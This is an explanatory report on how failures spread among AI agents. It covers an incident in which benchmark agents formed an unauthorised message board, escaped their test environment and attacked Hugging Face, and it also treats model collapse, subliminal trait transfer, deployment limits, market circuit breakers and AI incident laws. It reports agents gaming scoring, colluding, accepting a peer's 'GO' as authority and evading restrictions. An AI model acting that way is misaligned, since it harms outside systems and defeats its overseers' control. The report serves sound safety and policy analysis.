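*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened on the new board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The board began on the evening of July 8, when one agent asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

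Some of this growth had little to do with agents influencing each other. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them ran on the same model and faced the same obstacles. They might have found the same service and workarounds independently, just as Waymo's cars separately drove into closed lanes. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents in total, so only a small share used the board, and those were often agents already looking for a way around their task.

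Even so, the messages changed what agents did. When one agent posted a method for obtaining data from Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other work to pursue it. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the peak of the attack quickly joined in.

### Tasks with no solution

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. For 198 of them, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22 percent of all the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

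Some tasks could not be solved as intended because of design errors. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be solved by the route the task prescribes. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that models never solved. If both figures are right, models had already earned credit on about 70 tasks by some other route.

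OpenAI also let the agents run for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. An agent's chance of joining the board could rise the more it reasoned. A person with an impossible task and no deadline might also try doubtful methods, but would eventually complain to a supervisor. Training had rewarded the agents for finding a way to complete tasks, and OpenAI is now adding rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

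The accounts differ on the purpose of the intrusion. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and were mostly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program differed from the published one that the agents had studied, and neither the intrusion nor the extra work improved their scores.

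The attack therefore can't be an example of a reward loop strengthening behaviour as it happened, because ExploitGym was a test and the reinforcement had come earlier, in training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so the evidence for that reinforcement comes only from OpenAI, which withheld some details of how it had trained the main model.

### Taking up another agent's goal

The strongest evidence of a peer loop is that some agents with little of their budget left agreed to run experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results might help the other agents. An agent pursuing only its own score would have refused.

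Messages could also lead an agent to set aside its reservations. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after noting in its reasoning that its task did not permit harm to real systems outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. The error resembles accepting a false deadline from a colleague, but here the agent adopted a goal, and pursuing it produced more messages for others to read.

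OpenAI suspects this tendency came from training models to work in teams. In some tasks, agents use an official tool to divide work, and they score higher when they cooperate. The habit apparently carried over to agents without the tool. During one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes training then reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the reward loop was probably raising the g of the peer loop.

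Some agents resisted. A few read the board and declined to take part, and others objected to particular plans or tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent refused a proposal to email the owner of a data set. These objections show that the models retained some limits, but declining to take part did nothing to stop the 700 agents that stayed.

The scale of the incident also limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They caught the agents reading the transcripts making errors and could not rule out that these agents were being deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the interpretations of why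 individual agents acted as they did.

### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to step in. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access 54 days before the July 19 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on June 27, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, although responders had connected suspicious activity to the board. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

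After the July 4 outage, the leaders handling the response did not know the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the outage as a security problem, closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents rebuilt the board within days.

In terms of the feedback model, the repair removed what had accumulated but did not lower g enough to prevent a recurrence. The main model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, some of its tasks were still impossible, and agents could still find a shared place to write, so one new request for help was enough to restart the process.

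Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until July 20.

OpenAI accepts more blame in its public summary than in its technical report. The summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the report says only that they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises this difference. "Should" is fairer, since staff had seen agents communicate and reach the internet in an environment meant to prevent both. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who may stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they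 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What a test with fewer safeguards shows

OpenAI ran the agents without many of the protections in its products to measure their full ability. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed experts for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and they disagreed about how unusual this was. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing "totally normal" and said the models had changed. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey thought letting the agents get so far was probably somewhat reckless.

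OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, running the agents with the software and instructions that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

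If the hundredfold reduction holds, total attacks could fall by more than a factor of 100, because agents that rarely attack also give their peers less to imitate. If g fell in the same proportion, from 0.9 to 0.009, the multiplier would drop from ten to about one, and the total would fall roughly a thousandfold. Customers' agents also seldom share a place to write with thousands of others stuck on the same impossible test. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a well-protected product would behave this way.

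But OpenAI ran these checks itself, after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff as intended, but they let the test continue.

The protections aren't universal either. OpenAI recommends the reviewing model to customers, but they can choose not to use it, and a company can connect a model to its own software with its own instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, joined the attack when it ran without the usual barriers. The incident is most relevant to loosely governed settings, where nobody has installed the safeguards that OpenAI credits with stopping such behaviour.

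Four days before the note about the protein database, an agent filling in a spreadsheet had tried to break out of its restrictions because the task depended on files behind links it could not open. So the unusual behaviour did not begin with hacking tests either. Broken links and missing files are common in offices, and few employers check that every job they give an agent is possible.

### Models that learn from models

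A data loop runs more slowly, from one generation of models to the next. The early worry was that models trained on other models' output would steadily get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

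When each AI model learns from the output of the one before it, rare content drops out. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 items and a model learns from 1,000 items picked at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the phrase. A model trained without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, so later models probably won't learn it either. Small errors also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own.

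Keeping human data largely prevents this. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a tenth of the original text in each generation, quality fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where they kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulates, the error grows as

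1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which is about 1.55 after ten generations and never passes 1.65. Collapse is a real effect of discarding the original data, which a developer has little reason to do.

More recent work examines how particular habits pass from one model to another through text that looks fine. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

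Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a related problem in Google's Gemini models. Developers often train a model to imitate sample answers from another model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda found that deleting the answers that display an unwanted trait frequently works poorly as a safeguard. They studied negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

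Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the traits, so a developer can't be sure that a filter has removed them. The same process can pass on good behaviour, so a well-behaved teacher is valuable.

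An inherited trait grows stronger only if something also favours it, as a score does in reinforcement learning. With inheritance alone, a trait that kept 90 percent of its strength in each generation would be down to 59 percent after five. A developer who trains each new model on the previous one's highest-scoring answers is selecting for whatever raises the score, and may pass on a habit of cheating even after deleting every answer in which someone spotted cheating.

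## Which limits on a deployment stop failures from spreading

A company that deploys an agent usually can't see or remove the habits the model picked up in training, but it can limit the damage they do. The expected loss is the product of five factors: the number of copies, the actions per hour by each copy, the probability of error per action, the hours until the agent is stopped, and the average loss per error. Halving any one of these halves the expected loss, and only the error probability depends mainly on the model.

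Two frameworks set out the options. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) for policymakers worried about disasters on a national scale or worse. The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for Australia's industry department in August 2026. It distinguishes three kinds of deployment: those in which one organisation runs every agent, those in which several organisations share agreed rules, and those in which agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet. An organisation can do less on its own in the second kind than in the first, and less still in the third. Both frameworks list sensible measures but contain little data on how well they work, so the better evidence comes from experiments and stock markets.

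### Permissions and the harm per error

Stix and colleagues distinguish between a system's affordances, which are the things it can technically use, and its permissions, which are what it may do with them. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. They advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider every action it would make possible, and then cut permissions to the minimum, a rule security engineers call least privilege. The setting matters too, since a model is less dangerous transcribing old military archives than in a targeting system. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

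Engineers can set limits on a deployment today, although researchers still disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape control. One such limit helped end unlawful contact in Voroshilov's simulated asset manager.

These limits also reduce what the agent can do. Stix and colleagues expect people to loosen them over time, because each restriction gives up more value as systems improve. They also think future systems might persuade people to grant more access. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster, and some malfunction will then probably set one off. Reaching that state is plausible, given how many managers already want faster approvals, but the claim that a disaster would probably follow is weaker. Nobody can rule out every malfunction over a system's life, but most malfunctions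 do little harm, and the playbook has no estimate of how often a disastrous one would occur.

Permissions can also leak from one agent to another. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds can ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as an approved instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is to check authority at every action instead of once at the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During several days of negotiation, its manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only on the first day, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is another company, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

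### Rate limits and agent identification

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in an hour, and a spending limit caps how much it can pay out. If a company sets them just above its normal peak, they rarely interfere with ordinary work but still limit the damage from a failure. That peak is hard to know. A shop that bases its limit on October's traffic will keep customers waiting in December. If a group of agents shares a single limit, one faulty agent can use it up and stall the rest, so each agent also needs its own limit.

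A limit on each agent's actions fails if the agent can copy itself. Under a cap of 100 actions an hour, an agent running as 50 copies can take 5,000. The company therefore also needs to cap the number of copies and give each one a lasting identifier linked to a named person responsible for it.

Agents are fairly easy to identify inside one company but harder to identify across companies. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. The open internet has no widely trusted issuer of agent identities, so a blocked agent can come back under another name. The closest model for such an issuer is Let's Encrypt, a free service that helped make security certificates nearly universal on websites.

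### Staged release and the number of copies exposed

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a few copies first and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. The 10,000 agents that each made 600 decisions an hour and got one in a thousand wrong made 6,000 errors an hour. If those errors came from a new update, giving it to only 100 copies would cut them to 60 an hour. Staging also delays the update for the other copies, which matters most when the update repairs a security hole.

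The first stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A fault that affects one decision in a million has about a 6 percent chance of appearing in the first hour, when the 100 copies make 60,000 decisions. The chance rises to about 76 percent over a full day. A fault that depends on a particular date won't appear before that date, however long the stage lasts. Someone must also measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

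### Independent checks and fewer links

Using different models is meant to make errors less correlated, but models from different companies can still accept the same falsehood. The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents from several companies a shared chat and shared files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

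A label showing who created the file and from what source might have ended the search sooner than another model would have. A good check uses different evidence. For a refund, that could be the payment record, which stays the same however persuasive the customer or agent is.

Fixed forms can lower the chance that one agent's omission leads to another's mistake. Suppose a chatbot asks a booking agent for "flights to Sydney" without naming the departure city. The booking agent may assume that the traveller is leaving from head office, whereas a form with an empty departure field would make it stop and ask. A form can't detect a wrong city in that field, but a claim-checking program like the one Xie and colleagues built could. Two companies may also use the same field name, such as "deadline", to mean different things.

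Removing links between agents lowers ρ(A), the factor by which the routes an error can take multiply. It also deprives the agents of some useful information, and the links may be hard to find, as OpenAI learned from its agents' message board. A company that wants to separate its agents has to look for every place where one can write and another can read, including calendars and shared documents.

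### Monitoring, automatic stops and rollback

Monitoring shortens the response time only if reviewers can keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes capping each reviewer's workload and having the system slow or pause less important agents when the queue grows too long. Managers can test reviewers by planting known errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, they probably miss about 40 percent of similar real errors. The test takes reviewing time, and it doesn't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

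An automatic stop rule is hard to set well, because a low threshold halts healthy systems and a high one lets damage build up. Staff who face frequent false alarms may also switch the rule off.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works well for restoring software but poorly for reversing what the software has done, because restoring an agent's memory doesn't bring back money it has paid out. A waiting period helps by delaying when an action becomes final. If a shop held every refund for a day, it could cancel most of the wrong ones, but honest customers would also wait a day for their money.

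### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Stock markets have used fast automated systems for decades, and a failure at the broker Knight Capital tested several of these limits at once. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, and lost more than $460 million.

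Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped that function once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace the function, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The new code reused the old function's switch, so when orders of a new type arrived on August 1, the eighth server started the old function. It kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete, and 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

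Staged release didn't help, because the orders that triggered the fault began only on August 1. Monitoring produced a warning that nobody used. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Rollback made things worse, because when Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, those servers started running the old function too.

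Knight had no automatic stop on its total position. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked orders that exceeded it. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once. If losses built up at a steady rate, a stop after a full minute would still have kept them to about $10 million. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

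The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. Knight was legally bound by this rule and had a nominal limit, but it had no control that would stop the orders.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

That rule came six months after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US share values. A fund manager had set a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how high-frequency traders bought the contracts and then sold them on, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The 9 percent was a kind of rate limit, but the number of contracts it let the program sell rose with trading that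 the program had helped to cause.

At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The safeguard exists because many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that the pause gives buyers time to place orders that can meet those sales. The pause did not require anyone to know why prices were falling, and CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' full findings to September 30, 147 days later.

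CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The timing fits, but this is one case and the company was judging its own safeguard. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. The pause also did not protect connected markets. A second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny.

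FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. US exchanges began pausing individual shares after sharp price moves in June 2010. From 2013 they replaced those pauses with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price range and halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds. The price range prevents even the first penny trade, whereas a halt only limits how many follow.

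### Whether halts calm markets

Research on longer halts is less encouraging. In a 1994 study, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar periods without a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 percent higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. They matched the periods by the size of the price move, but exchanges often halt trading in a share because of important news, which could explain some of the difference.

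Expecting a halt can also change behaviour. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in the same year that traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may rush to sell before it, and so help to cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with it. A new rule there stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

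The magnet effect is mainly a concern where agents compete, as in an online marketplace, because most office agents have no reason to hurry before a stop. For competitive settings, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the exact trigger from participants. This makes the rule harder to game, but also harder for honest participants to plan around.

### Why an off switch may not be enough

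Switching off a model works well when it runs on known computers and nothing important depends on it. In other cases, Sienicki and Sienicki explain, the first problem can be finding the process. Knight's senior staff saw the huge positions as soon as the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

Someone must also have the authority to act. A reviewer who can reject an agent's requests may still have no power to stop the agent. When a failure spreads across companies, no single operator can halt all of it, and an operator that shuts down a shared service may worry about being sued for the interruption. Whether a public body could order the shutdown depends on the law.

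Stopping the most obvious part of a process may leave other parts running. In 2010, the fund manager's program went on selling for more than five minutes after the trading pause. In a multi-agent system, agents started by a supervising agent may keep working after it shuts down. Engineers can make the shutdown signal pass to every agent below the supervisor. They can also give each agent an expiry time, so that it stops within, say, an hour unless someone renews it. The expiry time still works if the signal is lost, but it may interrupt long jobs.

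The last obstacle is dependence. A hospital may have the legal right to switch off its scheduling system but hesitate because nobody remembers how to schedule operations without it. The problem grows the longer the system runs reliably, because staff leave or lose practice.

Fallback capacity is an alternative way of doing the essential work while the system is off. It rarely has to handle the system's full workload. Suppose a shop's agent handles 400 refund requests an hour, and the shop's six staff can together handle 120. Five hours without the agent would leave a backlog of 1,400 requests. But if only 100 requests an hour are urgent, the staff can handle all of those and let the rest wait. A manager who knows this can stop the agent without much hesitation. A second copy of the same agent would be a poor fallback because it probably has the same fault.

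The shop also has to rehearse shutting the agent down. It could switch the agent off on a quiet morning, measure the time until the last refund goes out, and see which other services fail. Having staff handle some requests every day keeps them in practice. Rehearsals inconvenience customers, and nobody has measured how much they shorten real AI incidents. But Yue would have learned from a single rehearsal that she couldn't stop her agent from her phone.

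### A refund agent with four limits

The same shop can estimate how much money each limit would save. Suppose it runs 50 copies of its agent, and an update makes them wrongly grant 10 percent of refund requests. Customers tell their friends, and requests rise from 400 to 1,000 an hour. Nine tenths of the wrong refunds average $20, and the rest average $320. Staff notice after 12 hours. The table shows the expected loss from one such update as the shop adds limits.

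| Limits in place | Wrong refunds paid per hour | Average amount | Hours until stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $50 | 12 | $60,000 |
| Staff approve refunds above $50 | 90 | $20 | 12 | $21,600 |
| Also, each copy makes at most 10 decisions an hour | 45 | $20 | 12 | $10,800 |
| Also, only 5 of the 50 copies get the update at first | 4.5 | $20 | 12 | $1,080 |
| Also, an automatic rule can stop the update after four hours | 4.5 | $20 | 5.8 | $520 |

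The second row assumes that staff catch every large error. If one update in ten has a fault like this, the expected loss per update is a tenth of each figure.

During a staged release, the automatic rule must count the updated copies separately. Suppose the agent normally grants 40 percent of requests and the faulty copies grant 50 percent. With only five copies affected, the share for the whole shop rises to just 41 percent, which nobody would notice. Those five copies make 200 decisions in four hours. A rule that stops the update if they grant at least 95 of those requests would catch the fault about 78 percent of the time and wrongly stop a sound update about 2 percent of the time. When the rule misses the fault, staff still take 12 hours to notice it, so the average time to notice the fault is 5.8 hours.

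The limits' effects multiply, so the value of each limit depends on which others are already in place. In an ordinary hour, staff would have to approve about 40 large refunds. At three minutes each, this takes two people and costs perhaps $50 an hour. If the shop had no other limits, staff approval would save $38,400 on one faulty update, enough to pay for 32 days of approvals. If the shop already had the other three limits, approval would save only about $920, enough for 18 hours. It might still be worth having to protect against fraud, or against a single enormous refund that no hourly limit would catch.

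These figures also assume that the limits don't fail together. If the refund cap, the hourly limit and the stop rule are all part of the agent's own software, one bad update could remove all three. Knight disabled its old function's built-in stop by moving a counter in the code. The limits are safer in the payment system, where an update to the agent can't change them.

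## Which laws and public institutions address the risk

A shop puts refund limits in its payment system to save its own money. When outsiders bear much of the harm, a company has less reason to take such care, and public rules have to supply the missing incentive. How much a rule helps depends on whether it covers the setting where the failure starts, how quickly it takes effect and whom it binds. Rules for general-purpose AI rarely do as well on these three counts as California's order against Waymo, which covered the freeways where the cars were failing, came within six days of the Route 101 incident, and bound the company that controlled the software.

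### Duties to report incidents

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that make some AI companies report serious incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they signed the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2, 2025 (the underlying legal duty) |
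| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Unclear, perhaps December 2, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2027 |

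The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

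The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out a separate duty for high-risk systems, which are those used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety parts of certain products. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, but an agent that clears an inbox or pays refunds generally isn't. Article 73 also requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

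It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 will apply in practice. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed most high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may not cover any systems until the new dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the Commission's final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, as not yet published.

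California's law took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its triggers are much narrower than the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
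- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

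New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers, almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes. The amended version takes effect in January. Its 72-hour reporting period starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by putting off a formal finding. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these penalties, although smaller ones also have to report.

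### How the deadlines compare with the failures

The next table assumes that a company discovers a failure the moment it begins and reports it at the last permitted minute. The OpenAI row covers the time from the day a team there saw agents reaching the internet to the alert that led staff to stop the tests.

| Failure | Duration | 24-hour report | 72-hour report | 5-day report | 15-day report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
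| Amazon's coding agent deletes a live system | 13 hours | 11 hours after the end | 2½ days after | 4½ days after | 14½ days after |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | About 5 days | 4 days before the end | 2 days before | At the end | 10 days after |
| OpenAI's agents communicate and reach the internet | 54 days | 53 days before the end | 51 days before | 49 days before | 39 days before |

Reports come too late to stop a failure that lasts hours, so that requires automatic stop rules. Even a 15-day reporting deadline is fast enough for a failure that builds over weeks, but the law may not require anyone to report it. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. It is doubtful that it would be reportable in California or New York, because nobody died and only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. The events of the weeks before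 the break-in, when a report could have helped most, would be even harder to fit into any of the definitions.

The deadlines also start only when someone notices the problem, so a 72-hour rule would not have shortened the eleven months that Anthropic's classifier gap went unnoticed.

An incident report can prevent further failures if it reaches others who use the same model. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws and promise only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A company that relies on a faulty model might wait a year for a summary that doesn't name the model. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, and it can keep details of a weakness from attackers. But Waymo's recall filing was public, so anyone could read which vehicles were affected and why.

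*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report also calls on California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The narrow triggers are a weakness for this purpose, because most of the evidence would come from small failures.

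Older laws cover some of these small failures without mentioning AI. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, which can include accidental deletion, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. EU rules for financial firms require them to send a first notice within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major. Both sets of rules apply to the organisation using the software, even if someone else made it.

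### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on July 23, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual accounts and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

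The order would take effect quickly. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue, which a company might be willing to pay briefly.

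A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The bill's best-known threshold, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, applies to only one kind of incident, in which a model causes harm that its developer or operator didn't intend. The other three kinds have no minimum harm: interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any pursuit of an unintended goal. Read literally, the last definition could cover an agent that keeps deleting email after its owner tells it to stop. If people gave agents 100 million tasks a day and one in a million met the definition, the department would receive 100 reports a day and might miss the important ones.

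The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion is reasonable for ordinary tests, because a developer that had to report every flaw it provoked might stop looking for them. But the Hugging Face incident began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it, and OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The bill doesn't settle this question, but it could by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

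The bill also might not cover the main model in that incident. It binds companies that offer a covered model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and OpenAI never planned to release that model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to the incident. According to the same press release, the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The federal government can therefore sometimes force a shutdown today, though with a law made for a different purpose.

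Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* questions whether a kill switch would work in practice, since models may copy themselves or disable the switch. A more ordinary obstacle is that users may depend on the model. The bill handles this better than its name suggests, because the department writing the rules would have to consider slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

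The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. California may act sooner. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and widen incident reporting. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) announced a new AI safety bill on December 7. *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that lawmakers want companies to disclose when they lose control of agents, which would cover many failures that SB 53 misses.

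Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would make it take effect sooner, but requires a two-thirds vote.

### Capability thresholds and outside testing

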